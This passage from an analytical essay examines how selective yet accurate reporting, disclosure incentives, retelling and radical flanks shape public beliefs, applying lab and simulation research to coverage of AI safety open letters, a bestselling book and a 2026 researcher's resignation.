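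Fair reporting pulls the reader's estimate back towards zero. This can help when other journalists exaggerate, and Mohseni and colleagues found that, averaged across all their settings, it was associated with smaller errors about the mean. But it doesn't improve accuracy when the other two practices are absent, and in the table's last row it overcorrects. They also point out that if people have a wrong idea of what is normal, journalists will choose the wrong events as extreme, or the wrong midpoint as balanced, and this will mislead people further.

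Mohseni and colleagues then gave their simulated readers confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits what one already believes. The further a report is from a reader's current estimate, the more likely the reader is to ignore it. At the strongest setting, the reader accepts about 32 per cent of reports one unit away and about 5 per cent of those two units away.

With this change, extremity bias can polarise an audience. Suppose the true mean is zero and journalists report only extremes, so that reports cluster on both sides with a gap in the middle. A reader who starts at −1 settles near the lower cluster, and one who starts at 1 settles near the upper cluster. Two readers with the same starting belief can also end up on opposite sides if they see different reports first. Someone who first hears about several severe cases of a disease may begin to dismiss reports of mild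 ones, and there are no reports of moderate cases to shift their belief back towards the middle.

Fair reporting, which seemed to help earlier, now makes errors larger because it can also produce two clusters of reports. The combination of extremity bias, fair reporting and confirmation bias misleads readers most. Hyperbole doesn't polarise readers in the same way, because it spreads the reports out but still leaves some in the middle.

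The simulated readers, however, never notice that reports with no middle values can't be a fair sample of a bell curve. Mohseni and colleagues suspect that their model may therefore understate the harm, but a real reader who noticed the gap might do better than a simulated one. The researchers also say that contradictory reports may confuse real people, which their model can't capture.

### Who does the selecting in a movement

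The reporting model fits the AI safety debate best if its "events" are individual experts' opinions and the audience is trying to learn what experts typically think. Newspapers might quote only researchers who expect a catastrophe and researchers who find the idea ridiculous. Some of the public could then conclude that experts expect a catastrophe, and others that experts dismiss the idea, while hardly anyone would hear from researchers with views in between.

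This can happen without a propagandist, because speakers decide for themselves whether to speak. A researcher who puts the risk at 2 per cent has less reason to resign publicly than one who puts it at 50. The effect on the audience could be the same as in the invented movement where the most worried members got most of the airtime. When worried researchers keep their estimates to themselves, the reports that reach the public become more reassuring.

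Funders select evidence by deciding which honest research gets done. Weatherall and colleagues describe "industrial selection", in which a company funds scientists whose methods already tend to give results it likes. The tobacco industry, for example, supported a researcher who had convincingly linked asbestos to lung cancer, because any other cause of lung cancer helped draw attention away from cigarettes. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) analyses this kind of funding and finds that the research is accurate and often of high quality, but still misleading on important matters. A philanthropist who worries about AI takeover could have a similar effect by paying for many sound demonstrations of AI systems misbehaving, as could an AI company by paying for sound studies of AI in medicine.

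Journalists and social media platforms then select from what speakers and funders have produced. Mohseni and colleagues think the debate about platforms pays too much attention to false content and too little to which accurate content users see. A platform that promotes the most dramatic posts introduces extremity bias into what users see of a whole movement, even if each person who posts is careful.

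Several of the models' assumptions fail for AI safety:

- Each simulated study is fresh evidence. Two AI researchers may have formed their estimates by reading the same papers, so hearing a second researcher may add little. The benefit of listening to more people is probably smaller than in the model.
- Simulated scientists exchange only numbers. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) makes this criticism of models like the one with the propagandist, which contain only "a very limited notion of 'argument'". A member of the public can hear a warning and find the reasoning poor.
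- The simulated scientists agree in the end, and on the right answer. AI researchers haven't agreed about the chance of catastrophe, so the models apply more easily to beliefs about what experts think than to beliefs about the danger itself.
- A bell curve stretches without limit in both directions. Catastrophe estimates lie between 0 and 100 per cent, and may bunch near one end.
- The propagandist works alone and sees everything. A movement has many people selecting for different reasons, and opponents who select the other way.

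The models show that true reports can mislead an audience and which way each kind of selection shifts its beliefs, but not how large the effect is in the real world. Nobody has measured an exaggeration factor or a reporting threshold for AI news, so the shift from 0.5 to 1.09 can't be converted into percentage points of public alarm. Weatherall and colleagues claim that their model shows somewhat more than what is possible, because historians have documented how the tobacco industry behaved, but that evidence is specific to tobacco. Related models that use formal logic to study how beliefs spread have the same weakness. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, reports that researchers have almost never calibrated them against data on how claims actually spread.

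### An audience that notices what is missing

The policy makers in the propagandist model take every study at face value and never ask why the propagandist sends them only failures. Economists who study disclosure usually assume a shrewder audience, and they often conclude that selective reporting does not mislead it.

Milgrom's classic paper *Good News and Bad News* (1981) models a salesman who may conceal facts about his product but can't lie about them, and a buyer who can tell when he is holding something back. Milgrom proved that in equilibrium (when each side is responding sensibly to the other) the salesman discloses everything that matters to the buyer.

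Suppose a product has a test score from 1 to 10, and the buyer knows the salesman has seen it. A salesman with a 10 will announce it. The buyer can infer from silence that the score is 9 or lower, so a salesman with a 9 will announce it too, to avoid being taken for someone with a worse score. The same reasoning applies to an 8, and so on down. In the end, the buyer treats silence as an admission of the lowest score. Economists call this unravelling.

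The same reasoning would help the policy maker who trusted the propagandist and was misled by three discouraging studies out of eighteen. Suppose she knows that scientists ran eighteen studies and that the propagandist passes on every one with fewer than five successes. She can then infer from the same three reports that the other fifteen studies had at least five successes each. A study is about 2.3 times as likely to reach five successes if the treatment works 60 per cent of the time as if it works 40 per cent of the time. Fifteen such results outweigh the three bad studies, and her belief that the new treatment is better goes from 0.40 to near certainty, at odds of about 13,000 to one.

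Shrewd audiences can still lose information when a speaker can convey only a few facts. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of what the salesman knows. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) studies a speaker who must choose a single true anecdote. Even a small difference between what the speaker and the audience want can lead the speaker to choose an extreme one. The audience corrects for this, so its beliefs are unbiased on average, but they are less precise because extreme anecdotes are a poor guide to the typical case. Listeners may therefore prefer a like-minded speaker who knows little to an expert whose aims differ from theirs.

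These results depend heavily on what the audience knows. In Milgrom's main case, the buyer can in effect verify the claim "I have reported everything I know". In the anecdote model, the audience knows how many anecdotes the speaker had and which way the speaker leans. Later work shows how disclosure breaks down without such favourable conditions:

- The audience doesn't know how much evidence the speaker has. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes this as a common theme of several models: a speaker with bad news can pretend to have no news.
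- The audience has only a few options. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) points out that full disclosure requires an audience that responds to every small improvement in the news. A legislator who can only vote yes or no doesn't, so a speaker can keep some facts back without losing the vote.
- Disclosure is expensive. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), a cost isn't enough by itself to prevent full disclosure. It must be large enough that some speakers would do worse by paying it than by letting the audience assume the worst.

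An audience's uncertainty about hidden evidence can also hurt the speaker. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a speaker who publicly commits to one experiment but can then run others in private and reveal only some of the results. If the speaker could gain from this selection, and the audience is unsure enough how many other experiments the speaker could run, the speaker can't persuade as well as someone able to promise not to select results.

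Competition between speakers may help a less sophisticated audience. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition isn't generally enough to bring out all the relevant information, but that it can reduce or remove the need for a sophisticated audience if the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed. This is mildly encouraging for AI, where campaigners and companies each have a reason to publicise what the other leaves out. But both might leave out the same thing, such as a middling estimate that helps neither side.

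Unravelling is harder to apply to a movement than to a salesman. A buyer can draw conclusions from a salesman's silence because the salesman knows the facts and has an obvious motive. The AI safety movement has no single member who knows everyone's opinions and decides which to release. A reader who hears from three frightened researchers usually doesn't know how many others a journalist could have called or why they haven't spoken. They may be calm, busy, bound by an employer's rules, or frightened but convinced that saying so would do no good.

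Allowing for unreported evidence can therefore cause errors too. Suppose scientists had run only three studies of the new treatment, and all three were discouraging. The right degree of belief that the treatment worked would then be 0.06. But a suspicious policy maker who wrongly assumed that the propagandist was hiding fifteen studies with better results would be almost certain that it worked. Likewise, a reader who assumes that every researcher she hasn't heard from is unworried about AI could end up worrying far too little. Whether real audiences make such allowances is a question for experiments.

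## Experiments on selective messages and radical groups

The simulated policy makers believed whatever the propagandist sent them, while the buyer in Milgrom's model treated silence as bad news. Real people could behave either way, and economists have tested this by hiding part of the evidence from volunteers and paying them for accurate guesses. Psychologists have run experiments on what happens to a warning as people retell it, and on how a radical group changes the public's view of a moderate one.

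### Whether people allow for what they don't see

Selection neglect is an audience's failure to allow for what it was not shown. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested for it at a laboratory in Bonn. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one of the six and guessed whether their average was above or below 100. The computer then revealed more numbers, favouring those that agreed with the guess. After a guess of "above", it showed every remaining number over 100, and added lower numbers only if fewer than three of the remaining numbers were over 100. The participant then estimated the average of all six, and a closer estimate earned more money.

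In one round, participants who guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. They could work out that the two missing numbers were below 100. Such numbers average 70, so the best estimate was (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70)/6 = 110. A control group that saw the same four numbers, plus a 70 in place of each missing one, estimated 109.8 on average. The participants who had to infer the missing numbers estimated 119.4 on average, roughly halfway between the right answer and the 130 that someone would give if they forgot that anything was missing.

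Enke puts the results of all eight rounds on a scale from 0 (full allowance for the missing numbers) to 1 (no allowance). The 74 people who had to infer the missing numbers scored 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the 38 in the control group, depending on the statistical method. Their mistakes cut their expected earnings on the task from €10.32 to €6.33. Yet they all knew the rule by which the computer chose what to show, because they had to answer questions about it correctly before they could start. Most could also do the arithmetic. When Enke asked what numbers below 100 or above 100 would average, almost 80 per cent answered correctly.

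Few participants made half the necessary correction, although a score of about a half suggests that they did. Across three versions of the experiment, 60 per cent of participants were best described as making either the full correction or none. Only about half of the participants followed a reasonably stable rule from round to round, and 87 per cent of those were at one of these two extremes.

The invented movement with ten speakers shows why this matters for an audience's overall impression. Someone who hears only the three most worried members and takes them at face value believes the risk is 58 per cent. Someone who hears the same three but somehow allows perfectly for the other seven believes it is 23 per cent. If the audience divides evenly between the two, its average belief is 41 per cent, although nobody in it believes that. An audience that hears only the five calmest members would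 similarly divide between 5 and 23 per cent, with an average of 14.

Enke then asked why people leave out the missing numbers. They might know that something is missing but find it too hard to correct for, or the missing numbers might never cross their minds. He ran further versions of the experiment to distinguish these explanations:

- The computer hid four of eight numbers at random, so there was no bias to correct and participants only had to count each hidden number as 100. Many still averaged what they could see, and neglect was about as common as before.
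- Every hidden number was a 70 if the participant had guessed "above", but the visible numbers were either easy to average (130, 130, 130, 130) or awkward (150, 104, 148, 114). Neglect was 0.2 to 0.3 higher with the awkward numbers, even though the hidden ones were no harder to work out.
- Participants read a one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers that the computer had not shown. Average neglect fell from 0.50 to 0.30, and the median fell from 0.50 to 0.10.

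These results favour the second explanation, though some people struggled even with the hint. They also suggest a simple remedy. A newspaper that quotes three frightened researchers could add that it contacted forty. But the result with awkward numbers is discouraging for a subject like AI, because readers following a technical argument probably have less attention left to notice who is missing from the article.

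In another version, 75 people first made six practice estimates and learned the true answers, but they still neglected the missing numbers as much as everyone else. In an earlier set of experiments, Enke showed participants the estimates of two other people who had done the same task, and the participants mostly stuck to their own estimates.

All of this took place in a laboratory in one German city, with numbers nobody had any reason to care about. Enke thinks correcting for selection is likely to be much harder outside the laboratory, because he deliberately made it simple in his experiment. I think he is right about the arithmetic, but real readers have defences his volunteers lacked, such as looking for a second source or ignoring a newspaper they think is sensationalist.

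Unlike Enke's computer, the senders in Jin, Luca and Martin's *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021) had a motive to hide information. They played a laboratory version of Milgrom's game, with senders as the salesman and receivers as the buyer. In Milgrom's model the salesman ends up disclosing everything, but these senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what the senders withheld.

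How much the senders withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and on average their expectations were accurate. So they kept quiet partly because they correctly predicted that silence would do them little harm.

Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when receivers did not get repeated feedback, which suggests that experience can teach people to distrust a sender who stays silent. Enke's participants may have had too little feedback to learn from, or people may become suspicious of a person more easily than of a computer. Readers of AI news get no feedback on whether a catastrophe estimate was right, but they can get feedback on claims about what experts think if somebody surveys the experts and publishes the results.

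Selection neglect can also make people too optimistic. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) found strong evidence of this in an investment game where people learned from the outcomes of others. The bias was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated, probably because shrewd investors turn down more of the bad projects, so the visible outcomes are less typical of projects in general. Someone who judges AI by the products that careful companies chose to release could make a similar mistake.

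### Risk messages passed from person to person

Most people who hear that an AI researcher is worried probably hear it from someone who isn't an AI researcher. Psychologists simulate this retelling with a diffusion chain, in which one person reads some material and passes a message to a second, who passes one to a third, and so on.

In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) had chains of ten people pass along information about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial chemical. As the messages travelled, they became shorter and less accurate, and grew less alike across chains. The sense of how risky triclosan was survived better than the facts, because people adjusted the message to fit what they already thought, and this influenced the next person's judgment. In computer simulations of the same process,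 small leanings grew more extreme, even when the original message contradicted them.

The chains are a good match for collective misleading because nobody in them needs to lie. Each person may sincerely write down what seems most important. Despite the word "amplification" in the title, the same process can also make a danger seem smaller. People in a chain who start out thinking that triclosan is harmless are likely to leave out its harms.

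A later experiment with the same chemical, reported in *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, shows the first step in a chain more closely. Participants read six articles about triclosan, for three minutes each and in random order. The sources included Wikipedia, Greenpeace and a cosmetics trade association, so each participant saw more than one side. Participants then had 17 minutes to write a message telling another participant about the chemical, a task similar to a campaigner's when turning research papers into a leaflet. Acute stress reduced the amplification of risk, so tense people do not always pass on a scarier message than calm ones.

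If retelling pulls a message towards what people already think, the effect could be stronger for AI than for triclosan. Most people probably have few preconceptions about triclosan, but many associate AI with a robot uprising, and many others with a chatbot that makes silly mistakes.

*Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* studied messages much simpler than a leaflet. Participants in a network faced a simulated disaster that might strike, and could send their neighbours a "safe" or "danger" signal. Safe signals set off chains of repetition more often than danger signals did, whether or not a disaster was coming. When one was coming, false safe signals spread further than true danger signals in the first round, but danger signals spread further after that.

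So an inexperienced group can be too easily reassured, and practice can correct this. That is a problem for people who fear extinction, because no one could learn from it afterward, but smaller accidents may provide some practice. The break-in at Hugging Face actually happened, so people can learn from it whatever they think of the longer-term risk.

### Whether a stated range costs a speaker trust

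Speakers could try to prevent some of this by stating their uncertainty. A researcher might say "between 5 and 30 per cent" instead of "a serious risk", which would leave the audience less to guess. But people might trust a speaker less if he seems unsure.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including a field experiment on the BBC News website. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range. This suggests that speakers who are honest about uncertainty lose less trust by saying "between 5 and 30 per cent" than by saying "we can't be sure".

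The result may not carry over to catastrophe estimates. The experiments used measurable facts, such as unemployment, where the range reflects imperfect measurement. A range of 1 to 95 per cent for human extinction reflects deep disagreement about how the world works, and readers might reasonably conclude that nobody knows the probability. That conclusion might be more accurate than one drawn from a single number, even if it lowered their trust in the speaker. The diffusion chains also suggest that a range may soon be lost as people retell it.

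### How radicals change the view of moderates

While the missing speakers in Enke's experiment affect beliefs because people forget them, a radical flank (the part of a movement with more extreme demands or tactics than the rest) may affect beliefs because it is hard to ignore. Psychologists have two rival predictions about how this changes people's view of moderates. Moderates may look milder beside the radicals (a contrast effect), or they may take on some of the radicals' reputation (an assimilation effect).

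*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested the two predictions in online experiments. In the first, 1,116 people, with equal numbers of Republicans, Democrats and independents, read about two animal rights groups. The description of the first group varied in its goal and tactics. The goal was either better conditions on farms or a complete end to eating animals. The tactics were either peaceful marches and teach-ins or more aggressive acts, such as blocking traffic and dousing meat lorries in blood and entrails. Everyone read the same description of the second group, which held peaceful demonstrations outside factory farms.

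People rated the second group's tactics as slightly less radical when the first group used radical tactics (2.15 on a seven-point scale) than when it didn't (2.28). They also supported the second group slightly more (5.25 against 5.01). But support for the first group was much lower when it used radical tactics (2.99 against 3.94), so it lost about four times as much support as the second group gained.

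A second experiment with 1,656 people replaced animal rights with climate change and gave similar results. On 100-point scales, radical tactics by one group raised support for the moderate group from 69.3 to 73.2 and lowered ratings of how radical the moderate group's tactics were from 19.1 to 14.9. People also said they were more willing to sign the moderate group's petition or attend its events. The effects didn't depend on political party in either experiment.

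Simpson and colleagues explain the gain by proposing that the moderates look less radical, which leads people to identify with them more and therefore support them more. But the researchers measured these steps rather than manipulating them, and people may identify with a group because they already support it. The second experiment also gave a hint of assimilation, because the radicals' remaining effect on support for the moderate group was negative after the researchers controlled for how popular participants thought that group was.

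In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) report two similar experiments, which they ran before seeing these results. Participants read an invented newspaper article about two protest groups, which were both peaceful, both violent, or one peaceful and one violent. In the first study, 485 people in the United Kingdom read about a campaign for greener catering at a university. In the second, 455 people in the United States read about a campaign against fracking.

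Appearing beside a violent group increased support for the peaceful group in the catering study, but not significantly in the fracking study. It didn't make the peaceful group look milder in either study. In the catering study, the peaceful group looked slightly more extreme beside the violent group than beside another peaceful one, although the article described it in the same words both times.

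The table gives the results of all four experiments as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. Researchers usually call a *d* of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The figures for Simpson and colleagues are calculated from their published averages and test results.

| Experiment | People compared | How extreme the moderates seemed | Support for the moderates |
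|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | 1,116 | −0.13 | +0.14 |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | 1,656 | −0.21 | +0.14 |
| Dasch and colleagues, catering | 319 | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| Dasch and colleagues, fracking | 305 | −0.06 (not significant) | +0.16 (not significant) |

The experiments agree more closely about support for the moderates than their significance tests suggest. The fracking study found a gain about as large as the two larger experiments did, but it had only about 150 people in each condition and would have needed about 600 in each to have a good chance of detecting so small an effect. An effect of 0.14 means that if you picked at random one person who had read about radicals and one who hadn't, the first would support the moderates more strongly about 54 times in 100.

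The experiments disagree about whether moderates seem milder, which may be partly because participants read about the groups in different orders. Simpson's participants read about and rated the radicals before reading about the moderates, which the researchers acknowledge makes a contrast more likely. Dasch's participants read about the moderates first. The increase in perceived extremity in the catering study is also only just statistically significant, so it could be due to chance.

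Dasch and colleagues also examined how moderate groups affect radical ones. In the fracking study, the violent group seemed more extreme and received less support (*d* = 0.54) beside a peaceful group than beside another violent one. In the catering study, neither difference was significant. The moderates in the fracking study benefited only among people who already sympathised with environmentalism, so a radical flank may be better at moving sympathisers between groups than at winning over sceptics.

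Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) studied a real protest in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*. They surveyed the same British people before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The protest may not have caused the rise, because the survey had no comparison group of similar people who hadn't heard of it, and a United Nations climate summit was in the news at the same time. Still, the change was in the same direction as in the experiments, and it happened among people following the news as they ordinarily would.

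All these studies measure how people feel about groups. None of them tests whether people end up with accurate beliefs about a group, let alone about the danger it is warning of. If radicals make moderates seem milder than they are, a movement that benefits from this is benefiting from a false impression. Simpson's results don't necessarily show such an impression, even though people who read the same description gave it different ratings, because "radical" may be a relative term like "tall". Someone who calls a man of average height short when he stands among basketball players may still know his height in centimetres.

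Researchers could tell the difference by asking factual questions, such as what the moderate group wants to ban and whether it would break the law. If people got these wrong more often after reading about radicals, the contrast would have misled them. Dasch and colleagues asked reading-check questions but removed people who failed them, so the analysis excluded some of the people with false beliefs about the groups. Simpson and colleagues measured opinions on the wider cause, including support for climate policies, and found that radical tactics made no difference to them. This is some evidence that a radical flank changes what people think of the groups more than what they think of the issue.

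None of these experiments used AI safety groups, so they don't show whether Stop AI helps or hurts PauseAI. A reader who has just seen Stop AI block a door might think PauseAI's demand for a worldwide halt is modest, though by most people's standards it isn't. Or the reader might assume that PauseAI blocks doors too. Simpson and colleagues expect moderates to gain more if they publicly distance themselves from radicals, and less if opponents persuade the public that the groups are the same, but they tested neither prediction. The fracking article told readers that the two groups had split over tactics, much as Stop AI's founders left PauseAI, and the moderates gained less there than in the catering study. But the two studies differed in too many other ways for this to be evidence against distancing.

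Another difficulty is that AI safety speakers differ mostly in what they believe and demand, and only a few break the law. In Simpson's experiments, the radical group's tactics affected how people saw the moderate climate group, but its demands did not. Calling for an end to all fossil fuels within a year, instead of a partial phase-out over fifteen, had no significant effect on any rating of the moderates. If the same is true of AI, a researcher who puts the risk at 95 per cent may do little to make a colleague at 10 per cent seem moderate. However, a probability isn't a demand, and the experiments didn't vary how likely each group thought disaster was. Simpson and colleagues suspect that tactics matter more because the public gives more weight to actions than to words. Resigning from a well-paid job, as Coxon did, is an action as well as a statement of belief, so it may influence people's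 view of other speakers more than a placard with the same message.

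## What AI safety letters, books and public warnings said, 2023 to 2026

The experiments on radical groups used invented organisations and articles. Since 2023, the AI safety movement has produced real documents, including open letters, a bestselling book and a resignation post. Anyone can compare these with what their signatories believed and what newspapers printed. This can reveal a gap between a text and its coverage, but not what readers believed.

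### The pause letter of March 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It asked whether people should automate all jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace humans, risk losing control of civilisation, or let machines spread propaganda. Someone worried about only one of these risks had a reason to sign.

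For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked early signatories of the letter calling for a six-month pause why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none of the signatories had much hope of a pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and one anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter.

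The signatories wanted the letter to draw attention to their concerns about AI. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, hoped to reach regulators, and the neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Many were worried about existing problems such as misinformation, fraud and careless engineering. James Koppel, who did worry most about existential risk, said the aim was to get as many people as possible on board with "some common ground". Everyone who replied agreed that AI development was moving too fast.

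The signatories accepted a conclusion without sharing the premises. This is almost the reverse of the majority slogans in the discursive dilemma, where members accepted the premises but not the conclusion. A reader who inferred from the long list of professors that they feared an AI takeover would have been wrong about most of those who answered the students.

Vardi's signature also makes it harder to say that every speaker was sincere. If signing a letter means asserting each line of it, he asserted things he didn't believe. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, described a looser standard, by which people sign a letter if they agree with it on average. That is probably how most people treat open letters. But when a newspaper prints the names under the text, readers can't tell which signatories agree with everything and which agree with very little. Struckman and Kupiec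 thought that the public heard the opinions of only a few famous signatories, such as Elon Musk and the institute's president, Max Tegmark, and assumed the others agreed with the letter, but they didn't count articles to check this.

The letter would also have misled anyone who took it as the movement's most alarmed position, because some members were more alarmed. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign it, writing in *Time* that it understated the danger and asked for too little.

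The students wrote their paper for a course, without peer review. About three-quarters of the people they emailed didn't contribute, and signatories with reservations may have been especially keen to explain themselves, so the paper can't establish what share of all signatories rejected the apocalyptic parts. Some of the early ones did, though, and early expert signatures gave the letter much of its credibility.

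### One sentence about extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other society-wide risks "such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it. The Center said it wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously, so the statement was partly meant from the start to inform people about expert opinion.

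The statement is only one sentence long, so Vardi's problem mostly disappears, because a signatory has only one claim to accept. But it contains no probability. NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* says the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed that extinction risk "should rank alongside pandemics and nuclear war". This is close to the original, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the dangers are equally large. The statement ranks priorities, and a small risk can be a high priority if it would kill everyone and few people are working on it.

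People who share the concern have given very different estimates elsewhere. The first figure below comes from NDTV, and the others are from the blog Astral Codex Ten.

| Person | Estimate | What the estimate is for |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Geoffrey Hinton, pioneer of deep learning | 10–50% | AI destroying humanity |
| Paul Christiano, former OpenAI safety researcher | About 50% | "Doom" shortly after AI reaches human level |
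| Daniel Kokotajlo, former OpenAI researcher | About 80% | AI killing everyone |

These numbers don't all measure the same thing. Christiano published a breakdown of his views on LessWrong in 2023, the year he gave the 50 per cent figure. He put the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46 per cent, but the chance that most people die in that time at 20 per cent. Someone who hears "50/50 chance of doom" and thinks of mass death will therefore believe his estimate is two and a half times higher than it is, even though nobody misquoted him.

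### Calls to prohibit superintelligence and to "pace the frontier"

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 is more specific, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met. Its signatories included Hinton, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, Steve Bannon (a former adviser to Donald Trump) and Susan Rice (a former adviser to Barack Obama). The introduction lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to extinction, so a signature doesn't show which of these concerns the signatory shares.

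Many headlines led with the royal couple and the word "ban". The word is a fair short name for a prohibition, but it leaves out the conditions for ending it. Stuart Russell wrote beside his signature that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", because it only required adequate safety measures. Someone who hopes that nobody will ever build superintelligence could sign the same text, but a report that the signatories wanted a permanent ban would be wrong about Russell.

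In July 2026 hundreds of AI company employees signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". NDTV describes it simply as a call for a slowdown. Amodei used almost the same phrase for an essay that September, and different outlets gave their readers quite different ideas of what he wanted:

- Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, describes a call for cooperation between companies and countries to "pace" AI by including more outside observers.
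- Business Today's *AI doomsday fears return* (2026) describes a call for a slowdown across the industry.
- Dossier, a newsletter hostile to the movement, describes a plan for "blanket restrictions" and an AI cartel.

"Pace" is easy to read in these different ways because it can mean controlling a speed as well as reducing it. Anthropic itself asked for a "lawful, verifiable way to work together to pace how we release powerful models", according to TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*. A company could release models more slowly without slowing the research behind them.

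Insiders who raised concerns that month didn't all want the same thing. Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and that he was "honestly not sure" (Slashdot, *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings*, 2026). Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose resignation post reached a large audience, suggested a temporary ban on any improvement to the models. A headline about insiders wanting a slowdown overstates Clark's certainty and makes Coxon's proposal sound milder than it was.

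### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding. Those conditions leave open the possibility that people could build it safely after learning far more. They don't soften the prediction about what would happen if a company succeeded soon, so the title is a fair summary of what Yudkowsky and Soares sincerely believe. They are nearly certain of this prediction, but a reader would be wrong to conclude from the title that AI researchers in general are.

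The book became a bestseller, as Singal notes in *Will AI Kill You?*, and it carried praise from people who used more cautious language. Former US Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke called it a compelling account of the existential risks that advanced AI "could pose". The security expert Bruce Schneier praised it as a book about "the very real risks of AI". Neither statement commits its writer to the view that everyone dies, but a shopper who sees a famous name next to the title may assume that person agrees with it.

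Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote in a LessWrong review that the book hadn't persuaded him of its thesis, that it left out counterarguments he thought crucial, and that its recommendations were poor. But he called its first two parts the best available explanation, for a general audience, of the basic case for worrying about misaligned AI. He said he would happily recommend the book to lay readers and hoped more people would read it.

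Shlegeris can sincerely recommend the book despite his objections, because a book can explain a danger well and still overstate it. But the recommendation can mislead people when someone repeats it without the objections. "The best available explanation" would be an accurate quotation on a poster, but it would leave passers-by thinking that Shlegeris shared the book's certainty. If every researcher with his reservations had kept quiet about the book, however, the public might have concluded that hardly any experts took even its basic argument seriously.

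### Jacob Coxon's claim about his colleagues

Coxon was unknown to the public when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from huge amounts of data. He had spent most of that time at OpenAI and the last few months at Anthropic. A former colleague quoted in Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* called him a "normal researcher" with typical concerns about the technology.

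He wrote that "the people building AI" sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. This is a claim about other people's beliefs, so it could be true or false regardless of how dangerous AI is. Unlike a catastrophe estimate, it could be tested now by surveying AI company staff.

"The people building AI" could mean nearly all of them or just a significant number. People say mosquitoes carry malaria, for example, although most mosquitoes don't. Coxon can't have meant everyone, because he went on to write that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes".

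Coxon also claimed that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If so, their mild public statements together made the industry sound calmer than it was. He rejects the label "whistleblower" because he believes he only said in public what AI researchers discuss among themselves.

TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reports that several colleagues backed him up. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, replied, "Jacob is correct here", and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, agreed that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", and added that senior employees were generally more concerned than junior ones.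 Business Today, citing the New York Times, reported that one employee wrote in an internal chat that "Jacob took the group chat public", and another replied that this was a good thing.

Even these confirmations differ slightly from Coxon's claim. His ran to the end of the decade and Hubinger's estimate runs to about 2036, so someone could accept Hubinger's figure and still think extinction by 2030 very unlikely. Marks also included outcomes other than extinction.

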